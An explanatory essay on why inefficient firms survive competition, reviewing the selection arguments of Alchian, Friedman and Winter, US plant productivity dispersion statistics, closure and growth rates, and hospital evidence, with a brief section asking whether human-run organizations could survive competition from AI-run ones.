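# Weak selection: why inefficient organizations survive, and whether human-run ones would survive competition from AI

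## The claim that competition removes inefficient organizations

Selection among organizations means that some grow and others shrink or close because of how they perform, whatever their members intend. Economists have often argued that selection removes inefficient firms from competitive markets, because a firm that wastes labour and materials has higher costs than its rivals, loses money and eventually closes. This is hard to reconcile with the productivity gaps between American manufacturing plants. Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, reported that, on average, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity in its industry makes nearly twice as much as a plant at the 10th percentile with the same measured labour, equipment and materials. If both pay the same for their inputs, each unit of output costs the weaker plant almost twice as much to make. The stronger plant could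 charge less than the weaker plant's costs and still profit on every sale, yet both are open.

### The selection argument

The modern form of the argument began as an attempt to do without the assumption that managers maximize profit. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that profit maximization gives managers no guidance under uncertainty, because each action has a range of possible outcomes and the ranges overlap. One plan may offer a higher average profit but also a greater chance of ruinous loss than another, and nobody can say in advance which of them "maximizes profit". Alchian therefore asked which firms survive instead of what managers aim at. In his account, firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whether the profits came from calculation, habit or luck.

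He illustrated this with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, and before long only the travellers on that road are still moving. An onlooker might call them far-sighted. If the petrol supply moves to another road, the travellers there start moving again, though nobody has changed direction. In his economic example, wages rise and every businessman says that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that already used little labour for their capital now have lower costs than the rest, and more of them survive. The average firm in the industry ends up using less labour, as textbook theory predicts, though no firm decided to.

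In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Friedman (1953) argued that a theory should be judged by its predictions, however unrealistic its assumptions look. An expert billiard player makes shots as if he knew the geometry and could do the sums in his head. Similarly, Friedman held, firms over a wide range of circumstances behave as if they were maximizing their expected returns with full knowledge of costs and demand. Part of his reason was natural selection. If a business happens to act as a maximizer would, it prospers and gains the means to expand. If it doesn't, it loses resources and can continue only if more come in from outside, as they do for a great many organizations.

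Alchian's version of the claim is weaker than Friedman's. Alchian's survivors need only be better than their actual competitors; he compared business to a race, which somebody wins even when all the runners are loafing. Friedman's survivors must do about as well as possible. The economist Stephen Enke argued in 1951 that active competition would produce this stronger result, because only firms near the optimum would earn enough to last. But *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) points out that selection can only work on behaviour that is present, so it cannot favour firms that maximize if there are none. Even Alchian's version makes the two plants puzzling, because the weaker plant has an actual competitor that is better.

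Neither essay measured how fast competition removes inefficient organizations. Friedman thought the better support for his hypothesis was that it had long been used without being contradicted, but he conceded that this record was extremely hard to document. Sidney Winter, the economist who pressed the question hardest, later complained in *Competition and Selection* (1987) that the selection argument had mostly served as a "crutch" for standard theory.

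### Winter's objection

Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, asked when selection would work as Friedman claimed. He built simple formal models of an industry in which firms grow and shrink. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalled that the result depended on assumptions about several issues that Friedman never mentioned. Winter's main point is that selection needs lasting differences between firms, growth by the better ones, and enough time. Hodgson remarked in *Optimisation and Evolution* (1994) that this critique is less famous than Friedman's argument.

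Competition can select efficient organizations only if differences in efficiency last. If efficiency varied randomly from year to year, closing this year's laggards would do nothing for next year's average. In biological selection, genes carry traits forward. Nelson and Winter (1982), in the chapter *Skills* of *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, found a counterpart in an organization's routines, which they compared to a person's skills. Much of a skill is tacit, meaning that its owner cannot fully explain it. Most swimmers do not know that they stay afloat by keeping more air than usual in their lungs, and a student who has memorized a paragraph on landing an aircraft still cannot land one. If a well-run factory depends on tacit knowledge, a rival cannot copy it from a manual, and the gap between them persists. Presumably, a good firm is also slower to reproduce its own methods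 at a second site for the same reason.

The evidence on this point favours the selection argument. Bartelsman and Wolf (2017), in *Measuring Productivity Dispersion*, report that productivity varies much more between firms in an industry than over time within a typical firm. But lasting differences between firms need not be differences in skill. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, a 2017 introduction to a journal issue, describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which performance is the sum of skill and luck, luck carries over from one period to the next, and extreme luck is fairly common. Over time, the best results in the model come increasingly from luck, and selection can eventually work against the most skilled firms.

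Inefficient firms keep their customers unless efficient firms grow enough to serve them. In the models of Winter and of Nelson and Winter, firms grow by reinvesting their earnings, so the most profitable grow fastest and eventually dominate. That result depends on fixed prices and on a technology available to every firm. When Blume and Easley let prices respond, it no longer held in general. As capital moves towards one type of firm, prices change, and so does the ranking of firms by profitability. The process may never settle, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

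The evidence on firms is less clear-cut than either model. Bartelsman and Wolf cite several studies in which more productive plants were more likely to grow. Yet *Systematic Differences and Random Rates*, a paper on firm growth, points to evidence that low-cost firms do not steadily outgrow high-cost ones. Growth looks closer to random, and on average proportional to a firm's existing size, a pattern known as Gibrat's law. The findings are compatible if productivity helps a firm grow but its effect is small compared with everything else that changes the firm's sales.

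A small advantage in efficiency takes a long time to change a market. Suppose efficient and inefficient firms each begin with half of a market, and the efficient group gains on the other by 2% a year. After ten years it has 55% of the market. It needs about 110 years to reach 90%, compared with 23 years if it gains 10% a year. Meanwhile, conditions change and begin to favor different firms. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* also describes simulations by Carroll and Harrison, who used models of competition common in organizational sociology. Their simulated populations took a very long time to settle, and in many runs a weaker strategy that had gained an early foothold was never displaced.

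### Efficiency, profitability and survival

Arguments about selection slide easily from "efficient" to "profitable" to "still in business". Each step can fail.

Efficiency is how much an organization produces from given inputs. Output per worker is the familiar measure, but it depends on how much equipment each worker has. Economists therefore prefer total factor productivity (TFP), which is output divided by a weighted combination of all measured inputs:

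A = Y / (K^a L^b M^c)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, M is materials, and A is TFP. The exponents are weights. The weight a is the percentage by which output rises when capital alone rises by 1%, and b and c are the equivalent percentages for labour and materials. If doubling every input doubles output, and firms keep their costs as low as they can, each weight equals that input's share of total cost, so researchers can use cost shares to set the weights.

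If the weights are 0.25 for capital, 0.25 for labour and 0.5 for materials, a plant with 16 machines, 16 workers and 100 tonnes of material has a combined input of 2 × 2 × 10 = 40. If it makes 80 units, its TFP is 2. A second plant that makes 40 units from the same inputs has a TFP of 1, so the gap between them is about the same as between the two plants at the start. A third plant needs 81 machines to make 80 units with the same number of workers and amount of material. Its output per worker matches the first plant's, but its combined input is 3 × 2 × 10 = 60, so its TFP is 1.33.

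Total factor productivity (TFP) is a residual, so it includes whatever the records miss, such as better machines and more capable workers. Most plants also report revenue rather than physical quantities, so a plant that can charge more because it has no nearby rival appears more productive. This bias doesn't explain away the puzzle. Syverson notes that efficient producers tend to sell at lower prices, so revenue figures on the whole understate how much plants differ in physical productivity.

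Profit is revenue minus costs, so it depends on prices and wages as well as efficiency. The plant with a TFP of 1 can earn more profit than the plant with a TFP of 2 if it is the only supplier in its district or pays much lower wages.

A profitable business can still fail by running out of money. Dutta and Radner (1998), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, modelled an entrepreneur who faces random earnings and chooses how much to pay out to investors. An entrepreneur who maximizes the expected value of those payouts, counting later ones for less, is certain to fail eventually, because this policy caps the firm's reserves and a run of losses will at some point exceed them. A more cautious entrepreneur earns investors less but may survive longer.

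Competition can also fail to favor profit maximizers when firms have market power. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that such a firm may do well to give up profit if the sacrifice reduces its profit-maximizing rivals' chances of survival more than its own.

Firms can also survive by luck. Alchian illustrated this with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. If the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. A firm's long survival is therefore poor evidence of good management unless one knows how many firms started out with it.

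### How to measure the strength of selection

The strength of selection is how much a given shortfall in performance raises an organization's chance of shrinking or closing in a given period. Selection can be weak or strong, and the claim that competition removes inefficient organizations does not specify which. Imagine an industry in which the average firm has a 5% chance of closing each year, and a firm 20% less productive than average has a 6% chance. Selection favors the average firms, but it would still take about eleven years for half of the less productive firms to close, compared with about thirteen for average firms. If the less productive firms had a 25% chance of closing each year, half would be gone in under three years.

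The direct way to measure selection is to follow plants or firms over many years and estimate how steeply closure and growth vary with productivity. Nobody seriously disputes the direction of the relation, but its steepness matters far more here. According to Syverson, more productive firms are more likely to survive in virtually every country, period and industry. The estimate should include growth as well as closure because a firm that shrinks from a thousand employees to ten still counts as a survivor, even though it has lost nearly all of its place in the market.

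The spread of productivity among surviving firms is an indirect measure of selection. Strong selection closes the least productive firms and moves business towards the most productive, so it should leave a narrow spread. But Bartelsman and Wolf stress that innovation and uncertainty about new technology widen the spread. A wide spread may therefore mean that unproductive firms survive for a long time, or that firms keep trying new things and the market sorts them quickly. Errors in the records also widen the measured spread, and they blur the relation between productivity and closure, which makes selection look weaker than it is. A wide spread is better evidence of weak selection when the same firms stay at the bottom year after year.

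### Human-run and AI-run organizations

An organization is human-run if people make most of its operating and management decisions, even if they use AI tools, and AI-run if AI systems make most of those decisions, whoever owns it. A law firm whose partners choose the clients, set the fees and hire the staff is human-run, even if software drafts every contract. A shop with a human owner is AI-run if AI systems order the stock, set the prices and schedule the staff.

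Some people expect AI-run organizations to displace human-run ones by doing the same work more cheaply. How large a cost advantage that would take depends on the strength of selection. If selection is strong, a modest advantage would be enough, and owners who preferred human managers could not keep them for long. If selection is as weak as the two plants suggest, human-run organizations could fall far behind and still survive for years. But the two plants show only how human-run firms fare against one another. On Alchian's account, survival depends on a firm's actual rivals, and a rival whose routines are software, and so easy to copy, might grow in a way that a well-run factory cannot.

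## How much productivity differs between producers of the same thing

The nearly twofold gap between strong and weak American plants comes from the 1977 Census of Manufactures. Syverson (2004), in *Product Substitutability and Productivity Dispersion*, used its data on roughly 200,000 plants to calculate plants' TFP in 443 narrowly defined industries, such as manufactured ice. For each industry he calculated the 90–10 ratio, which is the TFP of the plant at the 90th percentile divided by that of the plant at the 10th. Economists call the spread of productivity within an industry its productivity dispersion.

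Researchers usually report these gaps in natural logarithms, which turn ratios into differences. The average 90–10 gap in log TFP was 0.651. Since e^0.651 is about 1.92, the plant at the 90th percentile made about 92% more than the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. The standard deviation across industries was 0.173, so the ratio was about 2.3 in an industry one standard deviation above the average and about 1.6 in an industry one standard deviation below it.

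The figure of 1.92 depends on the weights in the TFP formula. Syverson gave every plant in an industry the same weights for capital, labour and materials, which assumes they all use the same technology. When he gave each plant its own weights, the average log gap rose to 0.986, a ratio of 2.7. For output per worker, which doesn't adjust for differences in equipment, the ratio was about 4.

### More recent figures

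The Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) jointly produce the *Dispersion Statistics on Productivity (DiSP)*, which cover American manufacturing for every year from 1987 to 2021. The headline charts compare the plants at the 75th and 25th percentiles, so their ratios are smaller than 90–10 ratios. The average 75–25 gap in log TFP rose from 0.462 in 1987 (a ratio of 1.6) to 0.532 in 2021 (a ratio of 1.7), according to the BLS's *How does productivity vary by establishment?* (2024). *Dispersion in Dispersion* (Cunningham, Foster and colleagues, 2022) reported an average 90–10 gap of 1.078 over the years 1997 to 2016, a ratio of 2.9, which is well above Syverson's.

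| TFP in US manufacturing | Number of industries | 75–25 ratio | 90–10 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syverson, 1977, same weights for all plants in an industry | 443 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Syverson, 1977, separate weights for each plant | 443 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, average for 1997–2016 | 86 | 1.7 | 2.9 |

Most of this difference probably comes from broader industry definitions rather than a real change since 1977. The newer statistics group factories into 86 industries instead of 443, so plants in the same industry make less similar things. Their beverage industry includes soft drinks, bottled water, ice, beer, wine and spirits, whereas Syverson could compare ice plants with other ice plants. The timing also fits this explanation. The official 75–25 gap was already 0.462 in 1987, against Syverson's 0.290 for 1977, and rose by only 0.07 over the next 34 years. A brewery does not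 compete with an ice plant, so Syverson's figure, though old, is the better guide to how far a plant can lag behind its actual rivals.

The official series is more useful for the trend. The BLS warns against reading much into changes over a few years, because the sample of plants rotates, but the rise since the late 1980s is clear. The rise is smaller when plants are weighted by the inputs they use, which makes larger plants count for more. On that measure, the average 75–25 gap went from 0.457 in 1987 to 0.489 in 2021.

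The gap widened most among the most productive plants. Cunningham and colleagues found that the log gap between the 99th and 90th percentiles grew by about 0.4 between 1997 and 2016, four times as much as the gap between the 75th and 25th. The gap between the 10th and 1st percentiles showed no upward trend, and it was also smaller. On average, the plant at the 99th percentile was 2.4 times as productive as the plant at the 90th, but the plant at the 10th was only 1.35 times as productive as the plant at the 1st. We would expect this pattern if very unproductive plants close quickly and moderately unproductive ones stay open. For output per hour, though, the ratios are closer, at 2.1 for the top and 1.7 for the bottom.

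A plant's age accounted for about 0.1% of the variation in TFP among plants in the same industry and year, which suggests that the weak plants are not mostly new ones that competition has not yet had time to drive out. Size accounted for 0.4% of the variation, and the state where the plant was located accounted for 0.6%.

An industry's productivity can grow even when its plants differ widely. In beverages, the plant at the 75th percentile was 3.3 times as productive as the plant at the 25th in 2000, and 1.8 times in 2021. In the industry that makes vehicle bodies and trailers, the ratio never rose much above 1.5. Yet from 1987 to 2021, overall TFP grew by 23% in beverages and by less than 2% in vehicle bodies and trailers. The pattern across industries is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues found that in high-tech industries before the 2008 recession, output per hour tended to grow faster when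 its spread was widening. After the recession, a widening spread of TFP in those industries was associated with slower TFP growth.

The two agencies published their first statistics for shops in September 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Dispersion Statistics on Productivity in the Retail Trade Sector* (2025) cover 27 industries at five-year intervals from 1987 to 2017. They measure sales per hour of work, because the retail census does not collect data on capital. They are also rougher than the factory figures, because the agencies estimate a shop's hours by multiplying its number of employees by its industry's average hours. A shop with two half-time assistants therefore looks half as productive as a shop with the same sales and one full-time assistant.

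*National Chains and Trends in Retail Productivity Dispersion* (Smith, Blackwood and colleagues, 2025) reports that the productivity gap between shops at the bottom of the range and those in the middle grew over the thirty years. When shops were weighted by employment, however, the middle of the range was narrower at the start and narrowed further. The paper attributes this pattern to the growth of chains, whose branches have similar productivity. Counting surviving shops would miss most of this change, because weak shops can stay open, and even fall further behind, while the typical retail worker moves to a shop about as productive as its competitors.

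An earlier version of the research, *Productivity Dispersion and Structural Change in Retail Trade* (Smith, Blackwood and colleagues, 2024), found that chains were more productive on average, but almost 20% of single-shop firms were in the top fifth for productivity.

### How much of the gap is real

The published gaps are based on revenue, so they tend to understate gaps in physical output. If one plant makes twice as much as another from the same inputs but sells each unit for half the price, both earn the same revenue and appear equally productive. Prices also make it harder to interpret the apparent rise in misallocation, in which less productive plants hold labour and capital that others could use better. In *Allocating Misallocation*, Blackwood, Haltiwanger and Wolf (2026) found that differences in plants' margins over costs contributed about as much to the rise as differences in how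 plants divide their spending among inputs.

Better workers can also make a plant look more efficient than it is. If one factory's employees produce 20% more per hour than a rival's and earn 20% more, both factories have the same labour cost per unit. A productivity measure based on hours worked will still rank the first factory higher, although it has no labour cost advantage with which to undercut the rival. Cunningham and colleagues, who measure TFP this way, report that productivity gaps within industries are closely related to differences in the mix of workers' skills and tasks. Their measure also leaves out investment in intangible assets. Some of the measured gap is therefore not a cost advantage, though other omitted factors, such as good management, may well provide one.

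A weak plant does not necessarily belong to a weak firm either. *Good Dispersion, Bad Dispersion* (2019) reports that most of the variation in what an extra unit of input would earn is between plants of the same firm. A company that finds it expensive to borrow may invest in one plant this year and another the next, so its plants differ even though it is using its money sensibly. Among shops, however, Smith and colleagues found that only 12% of the variation in sales per hour in 2017 was within firms.

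Survey forms also contain mistakes. American factories are supposed to report some amounts in thousands of dollars, and a manager who reports them in dollars makes them a thousand times too large. Other factories leave questions blank. The Census Bureau corrects suspicious answers and fills in (imputes) missing ones. Rotemberg and White (2021), in *Plant-to-Table(s and Figures)*, compared the original answers with the final data for 2002, 2007 and 2012. About 80% of plants had a change to at least one of the four values used to calculate TFP. The cleaning halved the standard deviation of revenue TFP and narrowed the 75–25 gap by almost as much, so the errors were not confined to a few extreme outliers.

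Cleaning the data can also remove real differences. The Bureau often fills a gap with the value it would expect from a typical plant in the industry with the same other answers. If a plant did not report its materials, the Bureau may predict them from its sales, which makes an unusually wasteful plant look ordinary. White, Reiter and Petrin (2016), in *Imputation in U.S. Manufacturing Data and Its Implications for Productivity Dispersion*, replaced these predictions with a range of values taken from similar plants. The spread of TFP was then wider than in the Bureau's version in 90% of industries in 2002 and 84% in 2007. Deleting extreme plants, as many researchers do, can remove real differences too. Rotemberg and White found that plants whose figures a Census analyst had verified were about twice as common among the deleted plants as among the rest.

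The Annual Survey of Manufactures, the main source of the official dispersion statistics, has the same problems. Kim, Rotemberg and White (2025), in *Manufacturing Dispersion*, found both misreported and missing answers in it, and showed that the Bureau's corrections dramatically change the measured spread. They use a statistical model of how a plant's figures vary together to identify answers that are probably wrong, then draw many plausible replacements instead of one best guess. Rotemberg and White had already tried this approach on the full census, to estimate how much output the industry seemed to lose through misallocation, a measure that depends heavily on the spread. After they removed extreme values, the result was fairly close to the one from the Bureau's data. This is some reassurance about the official figures, although both methods used the same limits to flag suspicious answers,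 and Rotemberg and White say they cannot be certain whether the Bureau's cleaning brings the data closer to the truth.

Another test detects measurement errors by comparing growth in a plant's recorded inputs with growth in its output. A factory that employs 100 people but reports only 50 appears to have twice its true output per worker. If it hires ten more people and reports them all, its recorded workforce grows by 20% while its output grows by perhaps 10%. When output responds weakly to recorded inputs in plants that look very productive, errors of this kind are probably the cause. *Misallocation or Mismeasurement?* (Bils, Klenow and Ruane, 2020) used this idea to correct American data for 1978 to 2013. The correction cut the estimated gains from moving labour and capital to better uses by 60% and removed two-thirds of the apparent worsening in allocation over time.

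In simple models, those gains grow with the square of the gaps between plants, so a 60% cut in the gains implies gaps about 37% smaller. By this rough calculation, Syverson's 90–10 ratio would fall from 1.92 to about 1.5. A plant that produces a third less from the same inputs is still a puzzle for the selection argument. The widening of the gaps over time is less certain, though Cunningham and colleagues point out that gaps in output per worker have also widened in administrative records, which suggests that survey errors did not create the rise.

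In his 2010 survey of the field, Syverson argued that productivity differs far more between plants than between methods of measuring it, and that a productive plant will look productive on any reasonable measure. He wrote that studies that tried several measures typically found little difference. This is persuasive on whether large gaps exist, since they appear in every version of the data. It is less persuasive on their size, since his own choice of weights moves the ratio from 1.9 to 2.7. Which plants look weak also depends on the version of the data. Rotemberg and White found that the cleaned figures explained only about a third of the variation in raw TFP within industries. The raw data contain obvious errors, so this is a severe test, but it is still a reason not to trust any single plant's rank.

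### How long the gaps last

The gap could stay twofold every year even if the plants at the bottom kept changing, with some catching up as others fell back. Selection would then have few lasting differences between plants to act on.

Economists usually measure persistence by relating a plant's TFP this year to its TFP last year. Syverson reports coefficients of roughly 0.6 to 0.8, so on average 60% to 80% of a plant's lead or lag remains a year later. If the same fraction carried over every year, gaps would close fast. At 0.8, a gap of 0.651 would shrink to 0.651 × 0.8^5, or about 0.21, after five years, and the more productive plant's advantage would fall from 92% to 24%. At 0.6, the gap would shrink to about 0.05, an advantage of 5%.

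This calculation probably exaggerates how fast laggards catch up, because errors in the records make productivity look less stable than it is. If a manager underreports a plant's output one year and reports it correctly the next, the plant appears to recover. Suppose that new errors account for a fifth of the variation in recorded TFP each year, and that true gaps shrink by only 5% a year. The measured coefficient would be 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, which is within Syverson's range. Compounding 0.76 over five years would shrink the gap from 0.651 to 0.165. But the original error, which accounts for a fifth of the recorded gap, or 0.130, drops out after the first year, and the remaining 0.521 shrinks by 5% a year to 0.403. After five years the stronger plant would still make about 50% more than the weaker one, compared with 18% more if the whole gap shrank at the measured rate.

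Suppose a share r of a true gap survives each year, and a share s of the variation in recorded TFP is real. The measured one-year coefficient is then s × r. After n years, the share of the recorded gap that remains is s × r^n, whereas compounding the one-year coefficient gives (s × r)^n. If true gaps never closed and 30% of the variation were new error each year, the coefficient would be 0.7 over both one year and ten. If there were no error and gaps shrank by 30% a year, the one-year coefficient would also be 0.7, but the ten-year coefficient would be about 0.03.

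A one-year coefficient of 0.7 fits both cases, so telling them apart requires following the same plants for a decade or so to see whether the ones at the bottom are still there. Bartelsman and Wolf find that productivity varies much more between firms than over time within a typical firm, which is evidence that the gaps last.

Other errors make productivity differences look more persistent than they are. The Census Bureau sometimes fills in a missing answer using the plant's own figures from earlier years, which makes the plant look more like its past self than it was. A factory with unusually skilled workers will also seem efficient for as long as it keeps them. In *The Effects of Editing and Imputation on Measured Plant-level and Aggregate Productivity*, Kim, Rotemberg and White (2022) listed the effect of data cleaning on persistence among the questions they had yet to study.

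Closures also affect the coefficient, because it compares only plants that were open in both years. A weak plant that gets worse and shuts down drops out of the comparison, while one that improves stays in. This makes weak plants as a group seem to recover more than they do.

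## How strongly low productivity predicts closure

Unproductive plants are more likely to close almost everywhere, as Syverson reported, but the difference in any one year is modest. Cooper, Haltiwanger and Willis (2024) estimated it for American factories in *Declining Responsiveness at the Establishment Level*. In the 1980s, 10.0% of plants closed in an average year. The paper measures a plant's profitability by how far its revenue was above or below what its inputs would predict, relative to its industry. Among plants with the same number of employees, a plant with log profitability 0.1 lower (about 10%) was 0.8 percentage points more likely to close the following year.

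If we apply this to Syverson's log gap of 0.651 between the plants at the 90th and 10th percentiles, the weaker plant would be 5.3 percentage points more likely to close each year. If the two plants are equally far from the average, their closure rates are about 7.4% and 12.6%. Seven in eight plants like the weaker one therefore survive the year, and the stronger plant's risk of closure is more than half as high as the weaker plant's. The calculation is rough, because profitability and TFP are different measures and both contain errors.

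### Survival over twenty years

Small differences in closure rates change the mix of firms slowly. Suppose a stronger and a weaker group start with the same number of firms, 4% of the stronger group and 8% of the weaker group close each year, and no new firms enter. After 20 years, 0.96^20, or 44%, of the stronger group and 0.92^20, or 19%, of the weaker group remain, so the weaker firms still make up 19/(44 + 19), or 30%, of the survivors. It takes about 52 years for their share to fall to 10%.

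A count of firms overstates the weaker group's market share if the stronger firms also grow faster. Suppose all firms start at the same size and surviving stronger firms grow 4% a year relative to weaker ones. After 20 years, each stronger firm is 2.2 times as large as a weaker one, and the weaker group has only 16% of the market.

New firms can keep the weaker group's share up. In *Chaos Before Order*, Cunningham, Pabilonia and colleagues report that new plants in American manufacturing industries averaged 6.1% of all plants a year between 1992 and 2015, about the same as the 6% of firms that close in the first year of the example. If a new firm replaces each one that closes, and half of the new firms are weak, then 38% of all firms are weak after 20 years. The share eventually levels off at a third, where weak firms open as fast as they close. If only a quarter of the new firms are weak,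 the share is 23% after 20 years and levels off at one in seven. The long-run share of weak firms therefore depends as much on the quality of new firms as on how quickly weak ones close.

*Chaos Before Order* also tests an older theory, in which a new technology attracts many new firms that try different things, and the unsuccessful ones later close. The data fit this theory in high-tech industries. When more new plants opened over a two-year period, the spread of productivity widened over the next two years and productivity growth slowed. In the two years after that, the spread narrowed and growth picked up. In other industries, productivity growth fell later and only slightly, and did not recover afterwards. Selection can apparently work within a few years when technology is changing fast, though the opening of new plants is only an indirect measure of innovation.

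The example also assumes that weak firms stay weak. A firm that catches up leaves the weaker group without closing, so competition can make an industry more efficient even if few firms close.

### Why closure follows profit

A plant can be efficient and still lose money. Suppose one bakery spends $1.00 on each loaf, including overheads, but has few regular customers and has to sell at $0.95. A second spends $1.20 a loaf but sells at $1.30 to supermarkets that have bought from it for years. The first bakery is more efficient, but it will close unless something changes, while the second can stay open indefinitely.

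Most studies cannot separate these cases, because they rely on revenue figures. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, used industries for which they had both quantities and prices. The products were nearly identical from one plant to the next, such as cardboard boxes, white pan bread and sugar. This let them split each plant's revenue productivity into two parts:

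revenue TFP = price × physical TFP

Physical TFP is the number of units a plant makes from given inputs. Revenue TFP combines efficiency and demand, which affect survival separately. Efficient plants tended to charge less, so earlier studies that relied on revenue understated the effects of both on survival.

*The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences* (Syverson, 2012) summarizes the finding that a shift in demand for a plant's product affected its chance of survival four times as much as a shift of the same size in its physical productivity. This is surprising in these industries, since a buyer has little obvious reason to prefer one plant's sugar to another's. We might expect demand to matter even more where products differ.

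The same research helps explain why efficient newcomers do not quickly displace older plants. New plants were more efficient on average than established ones, but they sold only a fraction as much. They closed this gap slowly, mostly by investing in winning customers. An inefficient plant that already has customers may well be less likely to close than an efficient new one.

Selection on profit is therefore stronger than selection on efficiency, but it is also limited. A plant that loses money can stay open as long as a lender or parent company will cover the losses.

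### Weaker selection since the 1980s

The relation between productivity and growth has weakened in the United States. In the working paper *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2018) used about two million yearly records of manufacturing plants from 1981 to 2010. They estimated how much faster employment grew over the following year at a plant one standard deviation above its industry's average TFP than at the average plant. The more productive plant makes roughly one and a half times as much from the same inputs. Their measure of growth covers both shrinking and closing, because it divides the change in employment by the average of the two years' employment, which gives a plant that closes a growth rate of −200%.

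| Yearly growth advantage of the more productive plant, in percentage points | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-tech, firm under five years old | 13 | 16 | 9 |
| High-tech, older firm | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Other manufacturing, firm under five years old | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Other manufacturing, older firm | just over 5 | just over 5 | about half a point lower |

Selection is much stronger among young firms. Among older firms outside high-tech, the more productive plant's advantage of 5% a year is small given its productivity lead. At that rate, the more productive plants would take about 45 years to go from half of the jobs to 90%, even if they never lost their lead.

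Closure alone shows a similar trend. In high-tech manufacturing, low productivity predicted the closure of young firms' plants more strongly in the 1990s than in the 1980s, then less strongly in the 2000s. Among other young firms the relation weakened throughout, while among older firms it changed little until the 2000s. Cooper and colleagues found that the average closure rate for all manufacturing plants fell from 10.0% in the 1980s to 8.3% in the 2000s. The effect of a 0.1 difference in log profitability on the closure rate fell from 0.8 to 0.6 percentage points. In the 2000s, the same two plants at the 90th and 10th percentiles would have closure rates of about 6.4% and 10.2%. If two equal groups of plants closed at those rates for 20 years and no new plants opened, the weaker group would make up 30% of the survivors, compared with 24% at the 1980s rates.

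Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2020) found that the differences in productivity that should make some businesses grow and others shrink had become larger, while employment responded to them less. They therefore rejected the harmless explanation that fewer jobs move between businesses because businesses have become more alike. They concluded that the weaker response could account for a significant part of the fall in job reallocation, which is the number of jobs that businesses create and destroy as a share of employment. According to Cooper and colleagues, job reallocation averaged 33.3% a year in the 1980s and 27.3% between 2000 and 2019.

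The financial crisis is another possible explanation. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on the working paper, objects that the years after 2000 include the huge shock of 2008–09, while the earlier years have nothing like it. Decker and colleagues had tried to deal with this by letting the effect of productivity vary with changes in each state's unemployment rate, and by calculating the growth gaps for a year of steady unemployment. That should remove much of an ordinary recession's effect, but it is less convincing for a financial crisis, which may have cut off credit to good firms in ways that local unemployment does not capture.

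Turnover can also fall when selection is working. Before 2000, much of the fall in job reallocation came from the growth of retail chains, which were about 35% more productive than single-shop firms and opened and closed shops at about a fifteenth of the rate. Selection had moved business to more productive firms, which then had little reason to close. The manufacturing evidence is harder to explain this way, because it compares how plants respond to a given difference in productivity.

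The ageing of American firms explains only part of the change. Young firms reallocate more jobs, but Decker and colleagues attribute just a quarter of the overall fall in job reallocation to there being fewer of them. Among young high-tech firms, the investment rate of more productive plants was 8 percentage points above the average plant's in the 1990s but only about 3 points above it after 2000, so these firms did not simply buy machines instead of hiring. Outside high-tech, investment became more responsive to productivity in the 1990s and stayed that way, so some productive plants may have expanded without adding many workers.

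Cooper and colleagues used a model of how a plant chooses its workforce to look for the cause. They fitted the model to each decade and compared four explanations: changes in the shocks that plants face, less patient managers, greater market power, and higher costs of adjusting employment. Higher adjustment costs explained most of the decline, and market power explained very little. When the researchers put the 1980s adjustment costs into the model for the 2000s, it fitted the data far worse. The share of manufacturing jobs at plants whose workforce changed by less than 2.5% in a year also rose from 19.7% to 24.3%, which is consistent with higher adjustment costs. But the researchers inferred these costs from how plants behave, so the model does not identify what made hiring and firing more costly.

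The effect on productivity may be large. Cooper and colleagues estimate that higher adjustment costs lowered manufacturing productivity growth in the 2000s by about 8 percentage points. Decker and colleagues put the loss from weaker responses in high-tech manufacturing alone at up to 2% a year by 2010, though they warn that this figure depends on the curve they fitted to the trend.

### A hard test in hospitals

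Selection should be weak in health care. Patients often know little about a hospital's quality, insurance pays most of the bill, and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, pays prices set by the government. If these conditions protect bad hospitals, productivity should vary more among hospitals than among factories.

Chandra, Finkelstein and colleagues (2016), in *Productivity Dispersion in Medicine and Manufacturing*, found otherwise. They studied about 3.5 million Medicare patients who had heart attacks between 1993 and 2007, at 5,346 hospitals. They measured a hospital's output as the number of days its patients survived, up to about a year, and its input as the expected cost of each patient's hospital care over the first 30 days, given the diagnosis and the broad type of treatment. They adjusted for age, sex, race and 17 other medical conditions. Log productivity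 was 0.44 higher at the 90th-percentile hospital than at the 10th, so a patient there could expect to survive 1.55 times as long as one who received the same treatment at the 10th. The standard deviation of log productivity was 0.17, compared with 0.25 for ready-mixed concrete plants, whose product people also buy locally.

A day of survival and a tonne of concrete are such different outputs that this comparison is weak evidence about competition. The researchers also corrected the hospital figures for statistical noise, which narrows the spread. A hospital will look more productive than it is if it attracts patients who are healthier in ways the records miss.

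Chandra and colleagues' companion study, *Healthcare Exceptionalism?*, is more direct because it tracks where patients go. It covers heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia, and hip and knee replacements, which account for almost a fifth of Medicare hospital admissions. They found that hospitals with better survival, fewer readmissions or closer adherence to treatment guidelines had larger market shares and grew faster. The link with market share was substantially stronger among patients who transferred from another hospital than among those who arrived through the emergency room. Transfers allow more time to choose a hospital than emergencies do, so this is good evidence that choice drives the pattern, though some of the difference may instead reflect transfers to large hospitals with specialist equipment.

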